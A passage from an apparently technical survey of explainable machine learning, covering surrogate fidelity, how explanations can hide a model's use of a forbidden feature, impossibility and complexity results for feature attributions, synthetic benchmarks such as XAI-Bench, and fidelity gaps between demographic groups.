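A surrogate can match a black box on every case and still use different features. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove this with two features that always have the same value. The black box reads only $x_2$, which we can suppose the law forbids it to use, and the surrogate reads only $x_1$, which is allowed:

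$$b(x) = \mathbf{1}[x_2 \ge 0], \qquad c(x) = \mathbf{1}[x_1 \ge 0]$$

Since $x_1 = x_2$ in every row, the two conditions are either both true or both false. Fidelity is 100%, and more data of the same kind can't lower it. A reader of the surrogate would wrongly conclude that the black box complies with the law.

The features don't have to be identical. If they are normal variables with correlation $\rho$, their signs differ with probability $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$. At a correlation of 0.99, the surrogate still agrees with the black box 95.5% of the time.

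More generally, a misleading surrogate exists whenever the other features contain enough information to replace the forbidden one. Suppose a second model, which doesn't use the forbidden feature, disagrees with the black box on 2% of cases, and a readable summary disagrees with this second model on 1%. The summary then disagrees with the black box on at most 3%. Lakkaraju and Bastani base their general theorem on adding disagreement rates in this way.

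They also constructed an example from records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail. Their black box was a two-level decision set that used race and gender, and they adapted MUSE to produce three summaries of it. The summary that was allowed to use race and gender had a fidelity of 98.9%, and the two that weren't had 98.2% and 97.3%. These figures alone would give a reader little reason to prefer the summary that revealed the black box's use of race and gender. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) similarly warns that correlated variables often lead explanations to rely on different variables from the black box.

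Rows in which the features differ would reveal the difference between the black box and the surrogate. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$, for example, the black box returns 0 and the surrogate returns 1. If someone shuffled the two columns separately and queried the black box on the new rows, fidelity would drop to 50%. Such rows can also occur in practice, because one feature may change without the other when the population changes or when people alter their behaviour to get a better result. If the features always move together, however, the surrogate predicts the black box's decisions perfectly, and the difference matters only for questions about which features the black box uses, such as legal ones.

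Local methods avoid the problem only if they query rows of this kind, as interventional Shapley values do. For a case in which both features are positive, the output is 1 and the average is ½. Fixing $x_1$ alone leaves the average at ½, so $x_1$ correctly receives 0 and $x_2$ receives ½. LIME also finds the right feature if it perturbs the two separately. Observational Shapley values give each feature ¼, because each feature determines the other, and they would give the same answer for the surrogate. Any method that uses only the outputs on real rows cannot distinguish the black box from the surrogate, because the two are the same function on those rows.

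Global methods divide in the same way. BETA can't tell the two functions apart, because it measures agreement on rows of the data. TREPAN can, because it draws each feature's value separately, and so can partial dependence, because it changes one feature while leaving the other alone. Even accumulated local effects can distinguish them, since moving $x_2$ across zero within a narrow interval changes the output while moving $x_1$ doesn't.

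Hiabu and colleagues point out that two models can agree on all real data and still have different interventional Shapley values, because the values also depend on the models' outputs for unreal rows, which never occur in use. Someone could therefore hide a model's use of a forbidden feature by designing its outputs on unreal rows not to depend on that feature. Averaging only over real rows prevents this, but it can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use if that feature is correlated with one it does use.

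*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns a related problem that arises from retraining a model. Its main theorem states that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two features carry nearly the same information, one equally good model may rely mostly on $x_1$ and another mostly on $x_2$. A faithful ranking must put a different feature first for each model, a stable ranking must give the same order for both, and a complete ranking can't contain ties. A computer has checked the paper's proofs, which guards against logical errors but doesn't show how often such pairs of models occur. The theorem also doesn't rule out a correct ranking for one fixed model, such as one that puts $x_2$ first for the model that relies mostly on it.

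### Attributions that fit both a rise and a fall

As Ana's case showed, even an exact Shapley value may not show how the output responds to a small change. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves this for attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions for a case add up to the difference between the model's output for that case and a baseline, such as the average output. It is linear if its attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of its attributions for each model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a network's gradients along a straight path from a baseline input to the case.

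The theorems concern a reader who must choose between two hypotheses about a model after seeing its attributions. For example, the reader may want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower an applicant's score. Any rule for answering has some chance of being right when the score would rise and some chance when it would fall. For a coin toss, the two chances add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues show that no rule based on the attributions can guarantee a higher total if the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

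Two additive models illustrate why. Suppose incomes, in thousands, are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and an applicant earns 50. Both models' income curves have a height of 0 at 50, but between 45 and 55 one rises by one point per thousand and the other falls at the same rate. Both are level outside that range, so the first runs from −5 to 5 and the second from 5 to −5, and each averages zero. Lowering both curves by 50 points for incomes under 20, which a fifth of applicants have, brings each average down to −10.

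Because the models are additive, the applicant's Shapley value for income is the height of the curve at 50 minus its average, which is 10 in both. If the models treat all other features alike, the remaining attributions are also equal. A reader who answers "rises" with probability $p$ after seeing these numbers is right with probability $p$ about one model and $1 - p$ about the other. Averaged over the two models, any way of reading the numbers is therefore right half the time, the same as a coin toss.

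Bilodeau and colleagues apply their results to two practical tasks. One is recourse, where a person wants to know which change would improve the outcome. Our applicant can't tell from an attribution of 10 whether to declare a little more or a little less income. The other is finding spurious features, which affect the output but shouldn't. A third curve, at 0 for incomes above 20 and −50 below, also gives the applicant an attribution of 10, although her score would change only if her income fell below 20. Without the drop for low incomes, the rising and falling curves both give her an attribution of zero, although her score is sensitive to income.

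The impossibility result depends on how varied the possible models are. In a linear model with independent features, dividing the Shapley value for income by the difference between the applicant's income and the average gives the slope, unless that difference is zero. A rule that the score never falls as income rises would settle the recourse question without an attribution. The theorem concerns the worst case in a class of models, so it doesn't show how often attributions mislead people about the models they actually train.

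The result also doesn't cover every explanation. LIME isn't complete, because its coefficients need not add up to a particular value. With narrow weights, it would find a slope of 1 for one model and −1 for the other. A plot of the income curve would also show the difference, as would Shapley values for several people. If two otherwise identical applicants earned 48 and 52, their income attributions would be 8 and 12 under the rising curve, and 12 and 8 under the falling one. Shapley values at those two incomes could still miss a dip between them in a more flexible model, so this method requires some limit on how quickly the curve can change.

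Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy is to define the question precisely and then test the model directly. For recourse, this can be as simple as scoring the application again with a different income. To check for a spurious feature, one can take random cases from the region of interest, change the feature, and see whether the output changes. If it changes in at least 1% of such trials, 300 independent trials will miss the effect with a probability of at most about 5%. The number of trials needed doesn't grow with the number of features, a clear advantage over exact Shapley values.

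Direct testing requires permission to query the model, and the tester has to decide in advance which changes count. Attributions can still help the tester choose what to test. No one seems to have published a rebuttal of the theorems. The most natural objection is that they describe the worst case, which limits their scope but doesn't contradict them.

### Which explanations are hard to compute

An explanation may be well defined and still take too long to compute. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) compares local and global versions of several explanations for classifiers with yes-or-no features. Its main example is the sufficient reason. A local sufficient reason is a set of features whose values in one case fix the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A global sufficient reason must do this for every case, so it has to contain every feature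 that can change the output.

Local explanations can far outnumber global ones. Suppose a model approves an applicant when at least 11 of 21 features are "yes". For someone with 21 yeses, any 11 features form a sufficient reason, and none of the 11 can be left out. There are 352,716 such sets, but the only global sufficient reason is the full set of 21 features.

Bassan and colleagues prove that the minimal global explanation is unique. If the output depends only on features in a set $S$, and also only on features in a set $T$, then changing the features outside $S$ and then those outside $T$ does not affect it. The output therefore depends only on the features that are in both sets. A program that starts with all the features and discards unnecessary ones will reach the same result whatever order it uses.

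The table shows how hard several tasks are in the worst case. "Fast" means running in time polynomial in the size of the model. No one knows a fast algorithm for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems, and researchers believe that problems complete for the classes Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ are even harder.

| Task | Decision tree | Linear classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason, local | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
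| Check a sufficient reason, global | Fast | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest one, local | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find the smallest one, global | Fast | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Check that a feature is redundant, local | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check that a feature is redundant, global | Fast | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

A feature is locally redundant if it belongs to no minimal sufficient reason for the case, and globally redundant if this is true for every case.

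A program can check whether a set of features is a global sufficient reason for a decision tree by comparing the tree's leaves in pairs. The set fails if two cases that agree on all of its features can reach leaves with different labels. The minimal set is unique, so the program finds it after a few such checks. Checking one set is also easy for a local explanation, but finding the smallest one may mean searching exponentially many candidates. The same contrast holds for neural networks, although both tasks are harder. The global task needs only about one call per feature to a verification tool, a program that proves statements about a network, but each call may be slow.

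Linear classifiers reverse the pattern. For one case, each feature's weight and value show how much it supports the prediction, so a program can sort the features and take the strongest. For a global explanation, the program has to find out whether a feature can ever change the prediction. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" when the weights of the features present add up to at least 17, and the weights are 1, 6, 10 and 15. The feature with weight 1 changes the answer when the features with weights 6 and 10 are present and the one with weight 15 is absent, because it raises the total from 16 to 17. With a threshold of 15, it would never change the answer, since no combination of the other weights adds up to 14. Deciding whether some of a list of numbers add up to a given total is the subset-sum problem, which has no known fast algorithm for long lists of large numbers.

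Global explanations are not always harder to compute than local ones. For neural networks, which of the two is harder depends on the task. Checking whether a feature is necessary, meaning that every sufficient reason contains it, is fast for one case but coNP-complete for all cases. Counting how many completions preserve a prediction is equally hard locally and globally for each kind of model.

These results concern exact answers for the hardest possible models. Answers that can be computed quickly also aren't always informative. In the loan model, the minimal global sufficient reason consists of income, debts and employment status, but the risk officer can't learn from it how the score depends on them. Finding a short summary such as BETA's rule set is a different problem, so the results don't apply to it directly.

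*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) extends the analysis to GAMs. If each feature has a fixed list of possible values, a program can find the smallest local sufficient reason quickly, because it can look up the lowest and highest point of every curve. The same task is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for ordinary neural networks and tree ensembles. Assuming independent features, exact Shapley values are also fast to compute when the output is the sum of the curves. They become intractable when the output is a yes-or-no label, because the threshold introduces interactions between features. Explaining a classifier's score instead of its label avoids this.

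With continuous features, the result depends on how the model represents its curves. Local sufficient reasons remain easy to compute for splines, but Bassan and colleagues classify them as hard for EBMs and neural additive models. This is plausible for neural networks, since a deep network of modest size can represent a curve with exponentially many turns. It is surprising for EBMs, because a curve built from trees that compare one feature with fixed thresholds is constant between those thresholds, so a program can list all its values. The hardness result presumably relies on a broader definition of the trees. Bassan and colleagues recommend dividing continuous features into intervals, which the usual EBM software already does.

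Additivity helps much less with the one global task in the analysis, which is deciding whether a feature can ever change a classifier's label. When features take discrete values, this is coNP-complete for GAMs with any kind of curve, just as it is for neural networks and tree ensembles. A feature whose curve isn't flat may still never move the total across the threshold, and checking whether it can again involves the subset-sum problem. The task is fast for splines with continuous features, because the other features can usually bring the total so close to the threshold that any variation in the curve will move it across. An auditor who only needs to know whether a feature changes any decision in the existing records can avoid the problem by trying each of the feature's possible values on each record.

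## Experiments in which the right explanation is known

The impossibility theorems leave open how well explanations work on the models people train in practice. To find out, researchers need cases where they know the right explanation in advance. They usually choose a function, generate data from it, train a network on the data, and check whether the explanation matches the function. They can also change real data in a known way and check whether the explanation reflects the change.

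Both designs establish what is true of the data, but the model may have learned something different. Suppose a researcher invents loan applicants whose risk depends only on income, and gives them debts that closely track income. A network trained on these applicants may rely partly on debts. An explanation that names debts would then describe the network correctly, even though debts play no part in the formula for risk. Building the model by hand removes this doubt. *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs each synthetic data set with a handcrafted network that predicts it perfectly, and each pair isolates one kind of model behaviour.

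### A known function and two networks

Tan and colleagues used a function, $F_1$, of eight features that are each uniform on $(-1, 1)$. It adds up one part for each feature:

| Feature | Its part of $F_1$ |
|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $3x_1$ |
| $x_2$ | $x_2^3$ |
| $x_3$ | $-\pi^{x_3}$ |
| $x_4$ | $e^{-2x_4^2}$ |
| $x_5$ | $1/(2+\lvert x_5\rvert)$ |
| $x_6$ | $x_6\log\lvert x_6\rvert$ |
| $x_7$ | $\max(0, x_7) + \sqrt{2\lvert x_7\rvert}$ |
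| $x_8$ | $2\cos(\pi x_8) + x_8^4$ |

The function $F_1$ is additive, so each of its terms is the correct curve for that term's feature. The 50,000 generated cases also included two noise features with no effect. Two networks were trained on these cases, the usual large one and a small one with a single layer of eight units. The typical test error was 0.14 for the large network and 0.48 for the small one. By direct calculation, the outputs of $F_1$ have a standard deviation of about 2.4, so even the small network captured about 96% of the variance.

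The students' curves differed between the two networks, which shows that they followed the networks and had not simply recovered the formula. The large network's students stayed close to the true curves except at sharp turns, while the small network's students showed only their general shape. A student's error, measured against its own network, was 0.07 or 0.08 for the large network and 0.14 for the small one.

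In the revised version of the paper, Tan and colleagues added a control, a GAM trained directly on the true outcomes. Its error was only 0.02, so additive curves can represent the sharp turns, and the student missed them because the network had. The large network's student also predicted $F_1$ slightly better than the network did, with an error of 0.12 against 0.14. This makes sense if the network learned spurious interactions, which the student can't represent. Because the true function is additive, the network's squared error should equal the student's squared error plus the square of the gap between student and network, and $0.12^2 + 0.07^2$ is about $0.14^2$. An auditor looking for the network's mistakes would not see any spurious interactions in the student's curves.

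Tan and colleagues also used the curves to predict where the networks would be inaccurate. At points where the large network's curves differed from the truth, such as $x_6 = 0.3$, its error was 0.17 instead of 0.14. At points where the small network's curves matched the truth, its error was 0.42 instead of 0.48. Both differences are in the expected direction but small. If all the small network's curves had matched at those points, its error should have been close to 0.14, so the match was presumably loose or covered only some of the features.

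### Adding interactions

The next function included three interactions:

$$F_2(x) = F_1(x) + x_1x_2 + |x_3|^{2|x_4|} + \sec(x_3x_5x_6)$$

The student's curve for $x_2$ did not change, as the product example would predict, but its curve for $x_4$ gained a peak at zero. The peak comes from the second interaction, which equals $1/(2|x_4|+1)$ when averaged over $x_3$.

The students' error against the large network rose to 0.35, but additive curves could hardly have done better. By the formula, the part of the new terms that no sum of curves can represent has a typical size of about 0.34, nearly all of it from $x_1x_2$. If the network learnt the interactions roughly as written, combining this with the students' earlier error of 0.07 or 0.08 gives 0.35. The test is also mild, since the non-additive part accounts for only about 2% of the variance in $F_2$.

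Tan and colleagues later drew partial dependence curves and averaged SHAP curves for a network trained on the same function. All three methods gave fairly similar shapes. Tan and colleagues conclude that each way of allocating an interaction to single features is valid and that no measurement can rank them. Because the features are independent, the three methods estimate the same curves in theory, so this test could not have distinguished them.

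### Altered labels and hidden steps

To test the method on real data, Tan and colleagues altered Bikeshare, the bicycle rental data. They added 1.0 to the rental figure in every row with a humidity between 55 and 65, retrained the network and trained a new student. The new student's humidity curve had a bump in that range.

Humidity has little correlation with the other features. In the revised paper, Tan and colleagues repeated the test with temperature, doubling the rentals between 15 and 18 degrees without changing the "feeling temperature". This time a bump appeared in the curves for both features. They attribute this to the close correlation between the two, which leads additive explanations to spread an effect over both. The retrained network may also have spread the effect, since it could learn the change from either feature. If so, the second bump describes the network accurately,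 even though the labels were altered according to temperature alone.

An experiment using data on pneumonia patients avoids this ambiguity because the right answer is known for the network itself. Doctors sometimes divide a measurement into ranges, such as temperature into normal, mild fever and high fever. A network that receives only the range can't respond to differences within it, so its output must move in steps as the raw measurement changes. Tan and colleagues trained a network on such ranges, then gave the student the raw measurements and the network's outputs, but not the ranges. The student's curves for blood oxygen and respiration rate had steps in the expected places. The paper shows only these two of the 46 features.

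Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail example tested rule summaries of a black box that was known to use race and gender. Two of the three summaries failed because they hid this.

### XAI-Bench and correlated features

*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) introduces XAI-Bench, a test suite for local attributions. It draws features from a known distribution, such as a normal distribution in which every pair of features has the same correlation. A known function then labels the data, and the researcher trains a model on it. Because the distribution is known, the researcher can calculate the model's expected output given any group of features, and from that the exact Shapley values, which could only be estimated with real data.

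The table shows three of the suite's five measures for a neural network trained on an additive function, with a correlation of 0.5 between features. SHAPR is a version of SHAP for correlated features, MAPLE is the random forest method of Plumb and colleagues, and breakDown picks features one at a time by their effect on the output.

| | Correlation with exact Shapley values | Faithfulness | Monotonicity |
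|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| SHAP | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| MAPLE | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| breakDown | −0.13 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| Random numbers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.53 |

Faithfulness compares each attribution with the change in the output when the program replaces that feature alone with its expected value given the other features. Monotonicity measures whether the features' effects follow the order of their attributions as the program adds features one by one. The method with the worst Shapley values has the best monotonicity, but random numbers score about as well as everything else on monotonicity, so the measure is not very informative.

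Explanations generally became less faithful as the correlation increased, with LIME losing up to about 90% of its score at a correlation of 0.99. Some of this decline may come from how faithfulness is measured. Suppose a model adds two features that average zero and have a correlation of 0.99, and both equal 2 for some case. Replacing one feature with its expected value given the other, 1.98, changes the output by only 0.02, because the output depends little on a feature once the other is known. The interventional Shapley value of each feature is 2, which is how much it contributes to the sum. At very high correlations, a method scores lower on faithfulness if it reports this contribution.

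Liu and colleagues provide both kinds of measure. They recommend interventional averages for explanations that should be "true to the model", such as the reasons for refusing a loan, and observational ones for explanations that should be "true to the data", such as which genes influence the response to a drug.

Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) re-evaluated five methods on XAI-Bench. They found that correlation affected the quality of explanations more than the choice of method did, and that MAPLE outperformed the Shapley-based methods when correlation was high. Adding features worsened LIME's results the most, and exact methods became impractical beyond ten features. They warn that reliable results require repeated runs with different random seeds. MAPLE's advantage may not extend to every model. On a decision tree trained on simulated wine data, Liu and colleagues measured a faithfulness of 0.03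 for MAPLE and 0.53 for SHAP.

### The same test for global and local methods

A few studies compare global and local methods directly. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, tested partial dependence against LIME, SHAP, SHAPR and MAPLE. Their black boxes were 2,000 random formulas, each a sum of terms, so there was no training error. The right explanation of a case was the value of each term. When a term involved two features, they compared its value with the sum of the explainer's numbers for both. SHAP came closest to the truth, and every method got worse as the number of features and interactions grew. LIME failed on many of the harder formulas, so its average overstates its accuracy.

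They also trained additive models on real data. For a GAM of Boston house prices, the error (zero for a perfect explanation) was 0.001 for SHAP, 0.34 for partial dependence and 0.71 for LIME. For an additive neural network trained on the same data, LIME had a lower error (0.18) than partial dependence (0.28).

SHAP does well in large part because of how the test defines the correct explanation. If a group of features shares no terms with features outside the group, their exact interventional Shapley values always add up to the group's terms minus the average of those terms. The test adds the average back, so SHAP can lose points only through approximation error. For the product of two features, SHAP gives each feature an equal share and the shares add up to the correct output, so it gets full marks without revealing the interaction. The partial dependence curves for the same product are flat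 and give zero.

Amoukou and Brunel's 2025 test of R-LOCO also disadvantaged global methods, because the right features differed from region to region. A test could just as easily favour global methods. For example, partial dependence would be correct by definition if the right answer were the average output at each value of a feature.

Kim compared LIME, SHAP and partial dependence. In one experiment, Kim added a synthetic feature with a correlation of 0.9 to a small heart disease data set, and the feature that SHAP had ranked first fell to seventh. Kim sees this as a weakness of SHAP, but the drop alone doesn't show that SHAP was wrong, because a model trained with the extra column may rely less on the original feature.

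### Signals that nobody suspects

In most of these tests, the researchers knew which feature to check, but users often hope that an explanation will reveal a problem they haven't thought of. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted misleading signals in partly synthetic data and confirmed that their models relied on these signals. They then tested feature attributions, concept activation (which measures a model's response to a user-specified concept) and rankings of the most relevant training examples.

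None of the three was effective when the user didn't know about the signal, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions also pointed to spurious signals in models that did not use them, so a user can't tell from an attribution alone whether the model relies on such a signal.

In the newsgroup classifier, the word "Posting" revealed the defect. If an image classifier relies on background blur, even an accurate attribution can only highlight the background, and the user still has to guess that the blur matters rather than the objects there.

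*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a score for comparing all types of explainer when the spurious signal is unknown, and argues, more optimistically, that some may detect such signals. Both findings could be right, since a score can reflect differences between explanations that a person would overlook.

### Whether the results carry over

Sithakoul (2024), in *BEExAI*, objects that synthetic data like XAI-Bench's may not represent real situations. Liu and colleagues accept that there is almost certainly a gap, but point out that nobody knows the process that generated a real data set, so the exact answer is unavailable for real data. As a compromise, they simulate real data sets. For the wine data, they generated normally distributed features with the same correlations as the real ones, and labelled each simulated wine according to the most similar real wines. The simulation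 does not preserve gaps in the data or impossible combinations of values, which cause much of the trouble for methods that query unreal rows.

Failures on simple functions are more informative than successes. Carmichael and Scheirer note that ordinary neural networks have more interactions than their test models, and that these interactions involve more features. A method that fails on the test models is therefore unlikely to do better on ordinary networks, but one that succeeds may still fail on them.

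Researchers also disagree about what counts as the right explanation. *EXACT* (2024) argues that nobody can understand a model of several variables without knowing the distribution of its training data, and therefore defines importance from the data. *XAI-Units* defines it from how the model was built. If two features always have the same value and the model uses only one, the data give no reason to rank either above the other, but the model's construction assigns all the importance to the one it uses. An explanation could therefore pass one test and fail the other.

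Most tests of global and local methods also measure different things, so a student's error of 0.07 can't be compared with SHAPR's correlation of 0.93. Both kinds of method can be tested on whether they correctly show if a slightly higher value of some feature would raise or lower the output for a particular case. In the loan model, the student's income curve is right about this for all employees and for self-employed applicants earning less than 40. LIME with narrow weights is right for almost everyone. Ana's Shapley value of zero for income doesn't show whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower her output.

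## Measurements of fidelity and stability on real data

Nobody knows the right explanation of a model trained on hospital or credit records. Researchers can still measure how closely a surrogate's outputs match the black box's, whether the match is equally good for different groups of people, and whether an explanation changes when they repeat the calculation or alter the data slightly.

### BETA on depression records

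In the 2017 paper that introduced BETA, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues tested it on the medical history, symptoms and demographics of about 33,000 people. The black box was a five-layer neural network that labelled each person depressed or healthy. They compared BETA with LIME and with two kinds of rule model trained on the network's labels, interpretable decision sets and Bayesian decision lists.

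With five regions, BETA agreed with the network on about 85% of people, while LIME needed about 20 local models to match that. BETA also reached about 85% with an average of 10 tests per rule, while the other rule-based methods needed at least 20. BETA's rules covered 95% to 98% of people, and few people fell under more than one rule.

LIME produces linear models, which have no rules to compare by length, so Lakkaraju and colleagues built a variant, LIME-DS, that fits a decision set around each chosen case. The figure of 20 tests per rule applies to this variant, not to ordinary LIME. The figure of 20 local models does apply to ordinary LIME, but it depends on which local model one uses for each person, and they don't state how they chose it. Their comparison also uses a few local models to approximate the whole network, so it doesn't measure how well each one fits near its own case.

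In the 2019 paper on MUSE, Lakkaraju and colleagues repeat the comparison of rule lengths but give the agreement at 10 tests per rule as about 80%. They don't explain why this differs from the earlier figure. They found that decision sets shared the best results with MUSE when the comparison used the number of rules instead of tests, so MUSE's clearest advantage is in shorter rules. Both papers plot results only for the depression data. The later one reports similar results for bail and school records and for other kinds of black box, but gives no numbers.

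An agreement of 85% is hard to judge without knowing how often the network predicts "healthy", which neither paper reports. If it predicts "healthy" for 80% of people, a single rule calling everyone healthy would already agree with it on 80%, and BETA's rules would remove only a quarter of the remaining disagreement. If it predicts "healthy" for half, they would remove 70%. The choice of weights also matters, because tuning accepts any rule set with at least 85% agreement and 95% cover. The reported figures are close to these minimums, so a stricter setting might have given higher fidelity with longer rules.

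### Additive curves on five data sets

Tan and colleagues compared the curves from their tree and spline students with those from partial dependence, averaged SHAP values and averaged gradients. The gradient method multiplies the network's slope at each case by the feature's value and averages the results. For every method, adding up the curves gives a prediction to compare with the network's. The table shows the typical gap between the two predictions (the root mean squared error) for networks with two hidden layers.

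| | Bicycle rentals | Loan scores | Telescope signals | Pneumonia | FICO credit data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree student | 0.92 | 1.74 | 1.78 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Spline student | 0.92 | 1.71 | 1.75 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Partial dependence | 0.94 | 3.85 | 3.17 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Averaged SHAP | 0.96 | 4.83 | 2.15 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Averaged gradients | 1.20 | 5.93 | 2.93 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

The columns use different units, so only figures in the same column are comparable. The last three columns are in logits. An error of 0.15 logits would turn a probability of 50% into 54%, and an error of 1.78 would turn it into 86%. On the telescope data, even the students fail to reproduce a large part of the network's behaviour.

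The students have the lowest error in every column, as expected, because they minimise the same error that the table reports. Tan and colleagues accept that the ranking is unsurprising. The size of the gaps is more informative. An additive explanation's squared error is the sum of an unavoidable part, which comes from interactions, and an avoidable part. If the tree student's curves are close to the best possible ones, partial dependence on the loan data has an avoidable error of about $\sqrt{3.85^2 - 1.74^2}$, or 3.4 points. On the bicycle data the same calculation gives only 0.19, so almost all of partial dependence's error there comes from interactions.

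Correlated features are a likely reason for partial dependence's poor result on the loan data, because they move its curves away from the best additive curves. Tan and colleagues also found its curves much too smooth, which would add to the error.

An average of gradients can be misleading when a few of them are extreme. For a smaller network trained on the telescope data, averaged gradients had an error of 35.4, compared with 1.1 for the students. About 99% of the gradients were between −5.6 and 6, but 16 had absolute values above 1,000.

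The smaller networks were easier to imitate on four of the five data sets. On the loan data, for example, the tree student's error was 1.74 for the larger network and 1.15 for the smaller one. High fidelity may therefore mean only that the black box is simple. The exception was the FICO data, where the error was 0.15 for the larger network and 0.21 for the smaller one.

### Why individual SHAP values fit so well

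SHAP seemed to predict far more accurately before its values were averaged. When Tan and colleagues added up each case's own SHAP values to predict the actual bicycle rentals, the error was 0.37, compared with 1.02 for the averaged curves. On the loan data, the errors were 1.99 and 5.10 respectively. Tan and colleagues conclude that SHAP excels at local explanations and that people should use distillation for global ones.

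These figures don't support the first half of that conclusion. By construction, the SHAP values for a case and the average output add up to the network's output. Their sum must therefore be about as accurate as the network, whose own errors were 0.38 and 1.91.

Ana's Shapley values were 0 for income, −5 for debts and −10 for employment status. An explanation that gave −15 to income and 0 to the other two would have the same sum but be wrong about all three. Shuffling the attributions among the features in every row of the bicycle data would also leave the error at 0.37. Comparing the sum with the prediction can reveal a mistake in the calculation, but it can't show whether each feature has received the right share.

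The test is harder for the averaged curves than for the individual SHAP values. Computing a case's SHAP values requires the network's output for that case, but the curves are fixed in advance and must predict new cases from their features alone. The rise in error from 0.37 to 1.02 therefore measures the information lost when every case with the same feature value receives the same contribution, and isn't evidence that the individual values were correct.

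### Fidelity for different groups

The loan surrogate "income minus debts" was wrong only for the self-employed. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tests whether such gaps occur between demographic groups in real data by measuring fidelity separately for each group. It covers two global surrogates (a GAM and a small decision tree) and two local methods (LIME and SHAP). The table shows how many percentage points fidelity for the worst-served group fell below the average when the black box was a neural network.

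| What the network predicts | Groups | LIME | GAM | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 21.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending | Race (two groups) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Local methods didn't reliably have smaller fidelity gaps between groups than global methods. LIME fits a new model around each person, yet it had the widest gaps on the income and bar exam data. SHAP's gaps were zero on all four datasets, but only because its values add up to the prediction for everyone. When Balagopalan and colleagues limited SHAP to a subset of the features, as people often do to make an explanation readable, gaps appeared.

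The type of black box also mattered. A GAM can reproduce the logit of a logistic regression, which is a sum of straight lines. When Balagopalan and colleagues used logistic regression as the black box, the GAM's worst group was at most 0.9 points below average, while the tree's was up to 3.7 points below.

The bar exam figures are the most striking but also the least certain, because each is for the worst-served of five groups, and a small group's fidelity can vary a good deal by chance. LIME's figure had a standard deviation of 4.4 points over five repetitions. The worst-served group wasn't always the smallest.

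These gaps matter to an auditor who uses a surrogate to judge whether a model is fair. Suppose a black box approves 60% of men and 40% of women. If a surrogate copies it perfectly for men but approves an extra 10% of all women, the difference in approval rates looks like 10 points instead of 20. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, the surrogate misstates the difference in approval rates by exactly the gap between its average errors for the two groups.

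The errors in this theorem can be positive or negative, so they can cancel. If the surrogate wrongly approved 10% of women and wrongly refused another 10%, but made no errors for men, it would still show the correct approval rate for each group and the correct difference between them. Its fidelity for women, however, would be only 80%. An auditor therefore needs both the average signed error and the agreement rate for each group.

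Balagopalan and colleagues also tried to narrow the gaps. For LIME, they fitted each local model once, gave more weight to the cases it misclassified, and fitted it again. When the black boxes were neural networks, this narrowed the gaps on three of the four data sets, but some gaps of 1 to 2 points remained. They trained the trees on equal numbers from each group, but this didn't help consistently and sometimes widened the gap.

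Explaining a fairer black box gave mixed results. After the bar exam network was trained to predict more similar pass rates for different groups, the tree gave the same labels as the network about equally often for every group, with the average gap in agreement falling from 7.4 points to 0.8. But the tree still reproduced the network's ranking of students much better for some groups than for others, and the gap on this measure rose from 5.8 points to 7.0.

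### When the population changes

A surrogate that fits one group badly can lose fidelity when that group's share of the data grows. Suppose a surrogate agrees with the loan model on every employee but on only half of the self-employed. If one applicant in ten is self-employed, its fidelity is 95%. If the share rises to four in ten, fidelity falls to 80%, even though neither model has changed.

Suppose a second surrogate agrees with the model on 90% of each group. Its fidelity is lower than the first surrogate's on the original applicants, but it stays at 90% whatever the mix of groups. If the bank expects the share of self-employed applicants to be anywhere between 10% and 40%, the second surrogate has the higher worst-case fidelity.

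*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* builds this preference into the fitting through adversarial training, which finds the changes to the data that would most worsen the surrogate's fit and trains the surrogate to perform well under them. The paper reports that its explanations were far more robust to such changes than those from existing methods. Someone still has to choose which changes to prepare for, and a surrogate fitted for a changing share of self-employed applicants could fail if, for instance, incomes and debts stopped rising together.

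### Similar accuracy, different curves

A surrogate's curves may depend on the training algorithm as well as on the black box. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) compared many GAM training algorithms on real and simulated data and found that equally accurate GAMs can have different or even contradictory curves. GAMs that used only a few features sometimes missed patterns in the data and treated rare groups unfairly. In their view, tree-based GAMs offered the best balance of using few features, following the data and predicting accurately.

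Rare groups are at a disadvantage because fitting usually minimises average error. A condition that adds 10 points to the score of one person in a hundred accounts for about as much variance as one that adds 2 points for half the population. An algorithm that has to drop one of these features could therefore drop the first with about the same loss of fit, even though predictions for the people affected would then be off by about 10 points.

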